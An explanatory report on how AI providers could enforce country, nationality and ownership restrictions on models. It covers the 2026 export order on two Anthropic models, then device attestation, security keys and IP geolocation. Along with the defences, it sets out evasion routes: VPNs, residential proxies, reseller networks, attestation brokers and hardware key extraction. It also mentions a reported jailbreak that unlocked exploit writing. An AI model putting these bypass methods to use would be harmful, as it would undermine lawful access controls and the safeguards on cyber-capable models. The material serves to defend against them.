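# Detecting use of a restricted AI model from outside permitted countries: device attestation, workstation checks and session monitoring

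## What the restriction requires a provider to check

A restricted AI model is one that its provider, or a government, allows only certain people, organisations or places to use. The most capable models usually run in data centres and answer requests sent over the internet, so the provider never sees the user and has to rely on indirect evidence from the account, the device and the route the connection takes. This difficulty became public in June 2026, when a US order barred every foreign national from two models made by Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

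Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on June 9, the first for the general public and the second mostly for vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. On June 12 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export of either model. The requirement covered foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government was worried about a reported "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards, which might have given users access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the shutdown was total because the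 company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A second letter, dated June 26, exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The exemption made Anthropic's task much easier, because the company could use its customer records to check whether a user belonged to a listed organisation, instead of having to establish each user's citizenship as the first letter required. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

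Other providers have reason to plan for a similar order. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

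### Four different rules

Whether someone may use a model can depend on where they are, what nationality they hold, who owns their company, and where the computing happens. These facts require different evidence, and a check that establishes one may not help establish another, although news coverage often treats them as a single "ban".

A location rule requires a provider to check where a person is at the time of use. A permitted country is one from which the provider allows use, and Anthropic publishes a list of these for its Claude models. Russia and China are not on the list, and Anthropic turns away anyone physically present in either, as Meduza explains in *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). The June order was a nationality rule. Citizenship doesn't change when a person travels, and an internet connection doesn't reveal it, so a provider needs an identity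 document or confirmation from an employer. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Under an ownership rule, access depends on who owns the user's employer. The rule Anthropic adopted in September 2025 excludes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the entity operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that the law in countries such as China can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that its subsidiaries abroad are still subject to that pressure. Anthropic also feared distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's answers.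 The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* called the policy the first of its kind from a major US AI company. To apply an ownership rule, a provider has to check company registers and shareholder records, sometimes through several layers of holding companies.

The fourth kind of rule concerns data centres. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity, added up across linked sites,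 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The BIS announcement (2026) also refers to remote access to chips and servers. The licence requirement applies to hardware, so it does not cover someone in Shanghai typing a question into a chatbot. The same rule removed the export classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

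Three cases show how far evidence of location goes. Suppose a provider could locate every user perfectly:

| User | What a perfect location check reports | Anthropic's policy of November 2026 | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US citizen with a US employer, travelling in China | China | Barred | Allowed, on Anthropic's description |
| A Chinese national in Texas on a work visa, with a US employer | United States | Allowed | Barred |
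| A Singaporean in Singapore, working for a subsidiary that a Chinese firm wholly owns | Singapore | Barred | Barred |

Location evidence is enough to decide only the traveller's case. In the other two cases, the check correctly reports the user's location but passes a user whom at least one rule excludes. The traveller's position under the June order is less certain than the table suggests. Anthropic understood the order to cover foreign nationals, which would leave an American in Shanghai free to log in. However, Mayer Brown describe a licence requirement for "any export", and sending a controlled item to China is ordinarily an export whoever receives it. Anthropic never had to resolve this because it had cut off everyone. In the Texas case, the answer could change if the user had a green card instead of a work visa, because US export regulations do not ordinarily count a lawful permanent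 resident as a foreign person.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The June order depended on treating remote use of a model as an export, though the Commerce Department had for years told companies nearly the opposite. The Export Administration Regulations date from a time when companies shipped goods and installed software on the customer's premises, but they also cover some transfers that never cross a border. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if sending a chip design to China would need a licence, so would showing it to a Chinese engineer in Texas.

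Under the restriction, a person's home country is their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). A Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian, so a provider that checked only passports would misclassify some people.

The rule applies only where something is released. Someone who uses a hosted model receives answers, but the weights and source code stay on the provider's servers. Three BIS advisory opinions bear on whether this is a release. In 2009 BIS said that if a customer uses rented computing power to create controlled technology and then downloads it abroad, the customer is the exporter, not the provider. In 2011 it added that, because the provider is not the exporter, it needs no deemed-export licence for foreign IT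 employees who can see customers' controlled data on its network. The 2014 opinion covers the case closest to a chatbot: letting people run software in the cloud exports no software, provided they do not download it. Latham & Watkins credit this opinion with the rapid growth of online software services, whose sellers did not have to treat each customer interaction as a possible export.

The June letter took the opposite view and called access through an API, the interface by which a customer's programs send requests to a model, a "release". It cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. These "is-informed" letters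 are private and fairly routine. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how Commerce has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

Mayer Brown finds several weaknesses in the order. Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The three opinions were still on the BIS website. The military-intelligence power applies to named countries, but the letter required a licence for every country. The firm accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

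The government's position can still be defended. Latham & Watkins point out that the three opinions are specific to their facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. None dealt with software that writes new attack code on request. One could accept all three and still hold that a provider releases controlled technology when such code reaches a foreign user. Mayer Brown mention a similar, narrow reading, in which BIS sought to control the models' offensive output and made no claim over AI models in general. That reading would leave most models outside the dispute, while the broad reading might require any company selling AI services to foreigners to get licences.

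A court may still have to settle the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to set aside the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The suit was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS express power over remote access. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a second version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it was still pending at the end of June. The bill has become an argument against the June order, since Congress would have little need to grant a power that BIS already had. Dave McCormick, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, said of the remote use of advanced chips that BIS "has no authority to require a license".

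Sponsors wrote the bill with rented chips in mind, but it covers access to any item under US export jurisdiction "by a foreign person through a network connection". The person must be somewhere other than where the item is, and the Commerce Secretary must determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A Chinese national in Texas who uses a server in Virginia appears to fit that description. The bill leaves the controls to later regulations. If BIS wrote them for models in the same terms, providers would again face a nationality rule and the problem that Anthropic could not solve in June.

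### The restrictions in force at the end of 2026

Now that the June order is gone, the restrictions on ordinary users come mainly from providers' own terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make its Supported Regions Policy part of every business customer's contract, so breaking the policy breaks the contract. The current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, as Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had announced in October. It excludes people physically in an unsupported region, as well as companies registered in one and all their employees, even those who live in a permitted country. It also excludes companies anywhere in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake.

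Russian-language media reported this as a new ban, but Meduza compared the May and November country lists, found them identical and concluded that nothing had changed. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) presents the policy as a tightening but also reports that Anthropic calls the text a clarification of existing rules.

The part about employees is the hardest to check. According to *Сотрудникам белорусских компаний запретили работать с Claude даже за границей* (2026), an article on the Belarusian news site Charter 97, a developer who lives in Poland or Lithuania and works for a firm registered in Belarus is not allowed to use Claude for that job, whether through Anthropic's own apps, the API, a cloud platform or an authorised reseller. On this reading, the same developer could use Claude for a private project in the evening, on the same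 laptop and at the same desk, without breaking any rule. No test of the device or its location can distinguish the two uses. Charter 97 adds that Anthropic has not said how it will check a user's links to such a firm.

Nationality is not a listed ground for exclusion, and Kommersant reports that the ban on organisations applies regardless of their employees' citizenship. Some users suspect that nationality matters anyway. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their accounts after identity checks, though Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some holders of Chinese passports said they lost access after a check, while others said they kept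 it. If those reports are right, a Chinese passport is not enough by itself to lose a user their account, but it may still count as one of several signs that the user lives or works in an unsupported region.

OpenAI also restricts its models by region. The coding tool Cursor refers its users to OpenAI's list, "Supported countries & territories", in documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces. China was outside OpenAI's service area in September 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI's newest measure, in force since November 20, 2026, requires approval for third-party services that connect users directly to its models, such as routers and gateways that pass requests on to one model or another. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that approved partners must meet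 OpenAI's safeguard requirements and look into suspected violations. This gives part of the checking to companies with better evidence, because a gateway operator can see its customer's connection, while OpenAI may see only the gateway's server.

### Who breaks the rules

A provider deals directly with a client, the program that sends requests to the model. The client may be a browser, an app, a coding tool or a customer's server. The provider groups its records into sessions. A session is one continuous period of use by one account, and its record includes the connection data, the timing and the requests. The connection data include an internet address, which roughly indicates where the traffic comes from.

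Two common services, VPNs and residential proxies, make a user's IP address misleading. A VPN carries the user's traffic through another machine, and the provider sees that machine's address. A residential proxy sends the traffic through an ordinary home connection, so it looks like a household's. Using either service doesn't prove bad faith. Many companies require staff to use a VPN, and plenty of people use one for privacy, so a provider that blocked every VPN would wrongly flag many permitted users (false positives).

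The least serious violator is a traveller who lives in a permitted country, holds a genuine account and opens a laptop in a Beijing hotel, perhaps without knowing the rule exists. The IP address is usually accurate and the account has a long history at home, so the breach is easy to see and fairly harmless, and a severe response would punish a legitimate customer. However, if the traveller's employer routes all traffic through an office in Chicago, the session appears to come from Chicago and the traveller evades the check unintentionally.

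An individual using a VPN from an unsupported country is deliberately evading the restriction. The person lives there, wants the model for work or study, and picks a relay in a permitted country. The false address is often the only deception, and other details of the account or the device may contradict it. With network evidence alone, it is hard for the provider to tell this user from a subscriber in Toronto who uses a VPN for privacy.

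Reseller networks pool many accounts and sell access to people who could not get it themselves. The buyer may never run the provider's own client, because requests go to the reseller, whose machines pass them on. Those machines can be in a permitted country, so a location check may correctly locate the reseller but miss the buyer. Patterns in account activity are more likely to reveal a reseller, such as dozens of accounts sharing equipment or one account being used around the clock in several languages. Unauthorised resale and access from an unsupported region are among the triggers for Anthropic's identity checks, according to EconoTimes.

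The most difficult case is an organised group with a helper in a permitted country. The group might be a company, a criminal group or a state agency, and it has money and patience. The helper supplies what the group lacks, perhaps a name, a street address or a real computer on a real home connection, and members abroad operate that computer remotely. Because the device is genuine and is where it appears to be, the provider has to find out who is controlling it, which is a separate problem from locating it.

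Large organisations can use more than one method to get around the restriction. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises reports alleging that two Chinese companies, Ant Financial and ByteDance, reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, VPNs and account workarounds. An overseas subsidiary does not need to disguise its location, because it breaks the ownership rule under its own name from an office in a permitted country.

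## Verifying the device and the client software

A provider that wants better evidence than an internet address can ask for attestation, a signed statement, rooted in hardware, about which device is connecting and what software it runs. The client must supply a valid statement before the model answers. A chip in the device signs the statement using a key that the device's owner is not supposed to be able to copy. Without attestation, the server has only the client's own description of itself, which a competent programmer can alter.

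Attestation does not normally report where a device is or who is using it. An unmodified iPhone in Shanghai passes the same test as one in Chicago. To enforce a location rule, a provider has to combine attestation with something else, such as a list of approved devices or a location measurement that is reliable only if the device's software is unaltered.

### Attesting a laptop with a security chip

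*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out standard names for the parties to an attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes most internet standards, published it as RFC 9334. It is informational, so it defines roles and terms and leaves the message formats open.

The device, called the attester, produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with a policy and issues a result. The relying party, here the AI provider, uses the result to decide whether to answer a request. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence. A reference value provider, often also the manufacturer, supplies the measurements expected from good software. One organisation can fill several roles. For example, an AI provider might run its own verifier, or it might accept results from a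 customer's verifier.

Most business laptops contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or a protected part of the main processor that holds cryptographic keys. Each key has a private half that makes signatures and a public half that anyone can use to check them. The TPM comes with an endorsement key and a certificate for that key from the chip's maker. The computer's manufacturer adds its own attestation key when it builds the TPM into a machine, according to tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods* (2019).

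During enrolment, the firm's server checks that the attestation key is inside the TPM and not in a file that someone could copy. It encrypts a random secret so that only a TPM holding both the endorsement key and the attestation key can recover it. If the laptop returns the secret, the server accepts the attestation key. The attestation key can then sign statements about other keys in the same TPM, including that a key cannot leave it. As Microsoft's *1.3.2.2 Key Attestation* explains, a certificate authority can then trust that any use of such a key took place inside that TPM.

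The firm also records that this laptop is one of its own. The manufacturer's certificate cannot replace this record, because the manufacturer sells the same model in Denver and in Minsk. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

**Measurement at start-up.** Each piece of software measures the next one before running it. To measure a program is to compute its hash, a short number that changes if any part of the program changes. The firmware hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel. These hashes go into registers in the TPM that software cannot overwrite. It can only extend them:

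R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here R is the content of the register, m is the new measurement, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. If someone replaces the bootloader, the firmware records the change before the replacement runs, and the replacement cannot remove that record. The TPM takes no measurements itself, so the chain depends on the first code to run, which manufacturers try to make unchangeable.

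When the analyst opens the client, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The TPM signs a message containing the nonce, a digest of the registers, its firmware version and its internal clock reading. The laptop sends this message with a log of the individual measurements. Because the signature covers the nonce, the TPM must have signed after the verifier sent it, so a reply recorded last month would fail. The signature is recent, but the measurements date from the laptop's last restart, which may have been weeks earlier.

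The verifier first confirms that the signature comes from an enrolled key and that the nonce is the one it sent. It then recomputes the registers from the log, confirms that they match the signed digest, and compares each entry with the approved values. Most of the work is keeping those values current. A firmware update changes the hashes, so a verifier with a list even one day out of date will reject uncompromised machines. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes a similar workflow for network equipment. Approved values are easier to maintain there, because a company's routers vary much less than its employees' laptops and employees don't install their own software on them.

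The attestation result can reach the AI provider by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the laptop sends its evidence to the firm's verifier, receives a signed result and passes that to the provider, which never sees the list of software. In the background-check model, the laptop sends its evidence to the provider, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result. In either model, the provider then issues a short-lived credential that works only with a key in the laptop's TPM. Otherwise, anyone who copied the credential could use it from any computer.

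The provider must also set a maximum age for results and reject requests that rely on an older one. If the maximum is one hour and the result dates from 9:00, a laptop that stops meeting the policy at 9:05 keeps its access for another 55 minutes. A ten-minute maximum would cut that to five minutes, but it would require six times as many checks, and a verifier failure would lock out honest users sooner.

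After this process, the provider knows that a particular enrolled laptop started with approved software and responded recently. It knows less about programs that started later, unless the operating system keeps measuring them. It does not know whether the analyst is at the keyboard or someone abroad is controlling the laptop remotely.

### What the other methods prove

Most people who use an AI model do not have an IT department to enrol their computer. Several other technologies provide some of the same evidence with less setup.

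| Method | What a valid response proves | About whom or what | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM attestation | An enrolled machine started with approved software | One computer | Until the credential expires, usually minutes or hours |
| Apple's App Attest | The developer's own app holds a key in genuine Apple hardware | One installation of an app | The key lasts until the user removes the app or restores the device; each signature covers one request |
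| Google's Play Integrity | A recognised app is running on an Android device of a stated grade | The app and the device | The moment of the check |
| Device certificate | An organisation enrolled the machine that holds the key | One computer | Until expiry or revocation, often a year |
| Device-bound browser session | The key from login is still present | One browser session | Until the session ends, with a new proof at each renewal |
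| Hardware security key | Someone has the registered key in hand | The key and its holder | The moment of login |

With App Attest, an app creates a key pair in the Secure Enclave, the protected processor in Apple devices, and the provider's server sends a challenge. An Apple service then examines hardware data from the device and returns a certificate chain, which the server validates. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), a talk for developers in June, describes how the app later signs individual messages with the same key. These signatures, called assertions, need no contact with Apple. Each includes a counter that must increase, so the server can detect when someone records a message and sends it again.

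The attestation identifies the app partly by its developer's team identifier, which exposes a modified copy signed by someone else. The attestation is weaker evidence about the rest of the device. Apple's *DeviceCheck* documentation warns that App Attest "can’t definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system". The App Attest key survives app updates but not a reinstallation or a restore from backup, so a new key on an old account often has an innocent explanation. Apple tells developers not to reject one outright.

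Play Integrity returns verdicts about the user's account, the app and the device, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. The device verdict has three levels, which Google tightened in May 2025 for phones with Android 13 or later. The basic level shows only that the check happened on a physical Android device. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, the company cannot guarantee at this level that the phone is not acting as a proxy for something else, such as a simulated phone. A provider that has to enforce a restriction would therefore gain little from the basic level. The middle level requires a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's version of Android. The strong level also requires a security update within the past year.

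Mozilla already uses both services to protect a language model. Mozilla's code for the Firefox browser on iPhone performs one attestation and then signs each request to the server in front of its models. On Android, Firefox sends a Play Integrity token to the same kind of server. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) described the purpose as limiting the service to unmodified copies of Firefox from the Play store on Google-certified phones.

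Firefox for Android uses Google Play Integrity to keep bots off expensive servers, and users can sign in with a Mozilla account instead of supplying the token, according to a Mozilla explanation quoted in the forum thread *Mozilla Added Google Play Integrity to Firefox for Android*. Firefox shows that the engineering is practical, but Mozilla's problem is easier because a few bots that get through only use some computing time, while a provider of a restricted model may care about even one user getting through.

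A device certificate is the long-lived counterpart of the credential in the Denver example. A certificate authority signs the public half of a key in the laptop's TPM, and the laptop uses that key whenever it connects. The certificate shows that the organisation enrolled the laptop, perhaps eleven months ago, but contains no information about the software now on the laptop.

Device-bound browser sessions address the theft of cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. Malware can copy a cookie to another computer, where it works without a password. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes Google's remedy. Chrome creates a key pair for each session, stores the private key in the TPM or Secure Enclave, and must prove it has that key to renew a short-lived cookie. On May 28 Google made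 this generally available in Chrome on Windows and switched it on by default for users of its Workspace office software, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

A website that uses Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) can check that a user stays on the same device throughout a session, as Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. The website cannot identify the device, because Chrome protects privacy by sending no device identifier or attestation data. It also cannot confirm that a chip holds the session's key, since Chrome uses secure hardware only "when available", according to Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* guide. A provider could use DBSC to stop a subscriber in Toronto from copying a logged-in session to a friend in Minsk, but if the friend logs in directly from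 Minsk, Chrome creates an equally valid session there. Ackerman and colleagues plan to let websites attach sessions to keys they already trust, which would allow a company to connect sessions to its device certificates.

### Security keys and OpenAI's rule

A hardware security key is a small device that users plug into a computer or tap against a phone to log in. It signs a challenge from the website with a private key that never leaves the device, and it responds only to the genuine site, so a fake login page can't get a usable response. Security keys follow the FIDO standards, which also allow attestation. However, Birkholz and colleagues identify the attester in a FIDO login as the authenticator, which here is the security key. A website can therefore use attestation to check the model of the key but not the computer, and the same key works in a managed laptop and in a shared computer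 at a hotel's business centre.

OpenAI requires such keys from some users of its most sensitive models. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers models that refuse fewer requests for help with defensive work. In May 2026 the most permissive of these was GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI offered for tasks such as authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who join must pass an identity check with a government document, and that OpenAI also considers "device health".

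The login rule came in two stages. In the first, from June 1, individual members using the most capable and permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords, shortens sessions, alerts the user to each login and removes recovery by email or text message. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore a lost account. At that stage a passkey, the credential that replaces a password, could still be software on a phone or computer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026).

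Since September 1, individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey. Those without one return to the default level of access, according to *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026). Yubico (2026), which sells the keys, wrote that the rule covers all members of the programme. But when OpenAI announced the June requirement, it gave organisations an alternative. They could "attest" that their staff use phishing-resistant authentication through their own single sign-on (one login for all of an organisation's services). This attestation is a declaration by the organisation, not backed by a hardware signature.

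Under the rule, accounts no longer have passwords, so stolen ones are useless. The rule also stops members from casually sending a login to a colleague or selling it online. According to an article published by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standards, compromised accounts also become harder and more expensive to create, validate and resell. A seller would have to deliver a physical object or be present for every login.

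The rule does not stop a member from carrying the key abroad. Someone who passed the identity check in Denver can log in from a Beijing hotel, and the signature will be identical. The member could also mail the key to someone else, or log in and hand over the computer. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, each user must register a second passkey as a backup, so an account has at least two valid credentials, which can be kept in different cities. OpenAI's rule is meant to protect verified accounts from other people, so a provider that wants to enforce a location rule would need a different control.

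### Which clients can supply the evidence

What a provider can demand depends on the program that the customer uses.

A **phone app** is the easiest client to attest, because Apple and Google run the attestation services and distribute the apps. The provider has to add the check to its app and verify the results on its own server. Google allows 10,000 Play Integrity requests a day by default. A popular AI app would need many more, which developers who publish on Google's store can apply for. Play Integrity also requires Google's services on the phone, which phones sold in mainland China usually lack, so the check would exclude many people there as a side effect. It would also exclude someone in Toronto who had removed Google's software for privacy.

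A **company laptop** can supply the fullest evidence because the employer can enrol it, control its software and report its loss. The employer also pays most of the cost. If the employer runs the verifier too, the AI provider has to trust the employer's policy and inventory. That is reasonable for a customer the provider has vetted, but much less so under a rule based on ownership, because the rule may exclude the customer itself. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore may be excluded even though it can enrol its laptops as competently as any other company.

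An ordinary **browser** offers far less. No mainstream browser gives a website the computer's start-up measurements, and Google designed device-bound sessions to reveal as little as possible. Companies can do better by installing device certificates in browsers they manage, and Google Workspace customers can combine bound sessions with context-aware access, which lets an administrator set conditions for opening a service. For the public, a provider could move the restricted model from the browser to an app that supports attestation, but it would lose users who cannot install the app, such as people on borrowed or locked-down computers.

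**Coding tools** are hard to verify because many are command-line programs, which Apple's system doesn't recognise as apps. App Attest reached the Mac only with macOS 27, this year's release. When a developer could not get it to work in a test version, an Apple engineer replied in *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27* that it supported only full Mac apps running for a logged-in user, not background services or other "non-app processes".

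On Linux, a tool could request a signed reply from the TPM, but measurements from a kernel that a developer compiled themselves won't match any reference list. Developers also run these tools in containers and on rented machines, which may not have a TPM available. A provider could supply a companion desktop app that attests itself and signs requests for the tool. The provider would then know that the app was genuine and that some program on the computer had given it a prompt, but not which program. Requiring a security key at login is easier to introduce, and OpenAI's Advanced Account Security already covers its coding tool, Codex, though with the limits described above.

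The hardest client to verify is a **customer's server** calling the API. The server usually identifies itself with an API key, a long secret string, and may send requests with nobody present. Forrester points out that a hardware key is poorly suited to this. Requiring someone to touch the key for every request would stop automation, but if one touch unlocked many later requests, anyone who stole the resulting session could make those requests.

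Servers can also produce attestations, using trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas that encrypt their memory and can prove what code they run. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists such products from AMD, Intel, Amazon and others. A provider could use one to establish that a request came from an approved program on genuine hardware.

An attested program may still be acting for anyone. If it runs a customer-service website, a visitor in Minsk can type a question, and the server will send the AI provider the same kind of request it would send for a visitor in Denver. The attestation is correct, but it covers the server and not the visitor's device. To learn more, the provider would have to require the program to check its own visitors, read the code to confirm that it does, and approve the hash of that version. A company that releases new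 code every day would need a new approval for each release.

In practice a provider has to make its customer responsible for the people who reach the model through the customer's server, as OpenAI has begun to do by requiring approval for gateways. The customer could attest its users' phones and laptops and pass on the results with each request. The passport model allows this because a device can present one result to several relying parties. However, the provider would then be relying on a customer that earns money from every user it admits.

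### Relays, extracted keys and old devices

Many of these gaps come from clients that cannot attest. Limiting a restricted model to company laptops and phone apps would avoid them, but an excluded user could still find ways to pass the check, and many permitted users would fail it.

A relay forwards the verifier's requests to a compliant machine elsewhere and returns that machine's responses, so all the signatures are genuine. In its June talk, Apple warned that a compromised device could act as a "broker", producing valid App Attest attestations for modified copies of an app on other devices. An Apple engineer, answering a developer in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, said the warning referred to a device set up solely to generate attestations from a legitimate copy of an app and pass them to illegitimate copies elsewhere.

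A fresh challenge doesn't prevent relaying, because it proves only that the answer is recent, and a relay can fetch a recent answer in a fraction of a second. Requiring signatures on later messages gives more protection. In the same thread, the engineer confirmed that a second device could not sign with the broker's key, which stays in the broker's hardware. The broker can disconnect after a single check at sign-up, but it must stay online and take part in every request if the provider requires a signature on each one.

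Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* suggests requiring assertions at critical points, such as the download of premium content. For a restricted model, every prompt is arguably a critical point, and Mozilla's code shows that signing each request is feasible. The provider can also require that the encrypted connection end at the attested device. The broker then has to relay the prompts and answers too, so the provider sees the broker's internet address. Measuring the reply time would likewise give the distance to the broker, not to the person using it.

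Apple also offers developers a fraud metric, an approximate count of the keys that one device has attested for their app over the past 30 days. If a provider creates one key per account, as Apple recommends, a phone that a reseller uses for 200 buyers' accounts will have a count of about 200, and a family's phone perhaps two or three. The metric should expose a reseller that runs many accounts through a few phones. It will miss a person abroad whose cousin keeps one phone running for them at home, because that phone's count is one. Reinstalling an app also raises the count, so Apple advises developers to treat a high count as a reason to investigate, not to block someone.

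An attacker who extracts the private key from the hardware no longer needs a broker. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises an attestation key, or the factory process that installs it, can forge evidence. The attacker can then claim any software state from any computer. In October 2025 university researchers published WireTap and TEE.fail, two such attacks on server processors. They attached inexpensive equipment to the memory of machines in their possession and recovered the keys that Intel's trusted execution environments use to sign attestations. In 2023 another team extracted secrets from TPMs built into AMD processors by disturbing the voltage.

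These attacks require physical access to the machine and considerable skill. Those requirements reduce the risk in many uses of secure hardware, where the owner wants the protection and the attacker is a stranger. Under an access restriction, however, the person with a motive to attack the chip may own it and have months to work on it. A casual VPN user is unlikely to try, but a state agency or a large reseller might, since one extracted key can serve many users.

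The provider can limit the damage by revoking keys and by looking for a single device identity that appears in many accounts. Google says it changes verdicts automatically when there is evidence of excessive activity or a compromised key. The provider can revoke a key only after detecting its misuse, and an attacker who uses a key sparingly leaves little evidence.

Honest users can fail device attestation simply because their phones lack recent security updates. When Google began requiring a security update within the past year for its strong verdict, the number of strong verdicts on phones with Android 13 or later fell by about 14.5%, by its own estimate. Many phones stop receiving updates while they still work, and their owners can only fix this by buying another phone.

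Macs have a similar problem. App Attest on a Mac requires macOS 27 and two security settings that are on by default but that some developers turn off for their work. None of these requirements depends on the user's country. A new phone in Shanghai with Google's services and the latest update would pass at the strong level, while a four-year-old phone in Ohio might not.

Apple and Google advise developers to respond to a failed check with extra verification or reduced access. A provider under a legal order may not be allowed to give an unverified user any access to the restricted model, but it can still offer a less capable model, as OpenAI does for researchers who have no hardware key.

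## Locating the device

A provider can learn from attestation that an approved laptop is connecting, but a location rule also depends on where the laptop is. Evidence of location can come from the laptop's internet address, lists of addresses that VPNs and proxies use, the position the laptop reports, and the time it takes to reply. These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest for a user to fake, which differs from their order of accuracy. A satellite position can be accurate to within a few metres and still be easy to fake. Reply times are harder to fake because no user can make a signal travel faster than light, but they may only place a device within a thousand kilometres.

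### IP geolocation

IP geolocation estimates where a connection comes from by looking up its internet address in a database. A provider can do this for every request at almost no cost and without asking the user for anything. Each database entry gives one location for a range of consecutive addresses, so the estimate is poor when the users in that range are far apart.

*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four major IP geolocation databases on 37,302 observations from 175 countries, comparing each database's location estimate with the known position of a school or of a volunteer's measuring device. Depending on the database, the median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed networks, such as home broadband, and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Mobile operators send many subscribers' traffic through shared equipment that may be far from the phones. About 70% of the address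 ranges on mobile networks covered points more than 100 km apart.

Errors within a country don't matter much for a country rule. All four databases put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. Most of these errors involved neighbouring countries, such as a German address placed in France, but two databases put 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. At a 1% error rate, a service with ten million users would have the wrong country for 100,000 of them. One database, MaxMind's, gives an accuracy radius for each estimate, but the true position was outside that radius in 51% of cases.

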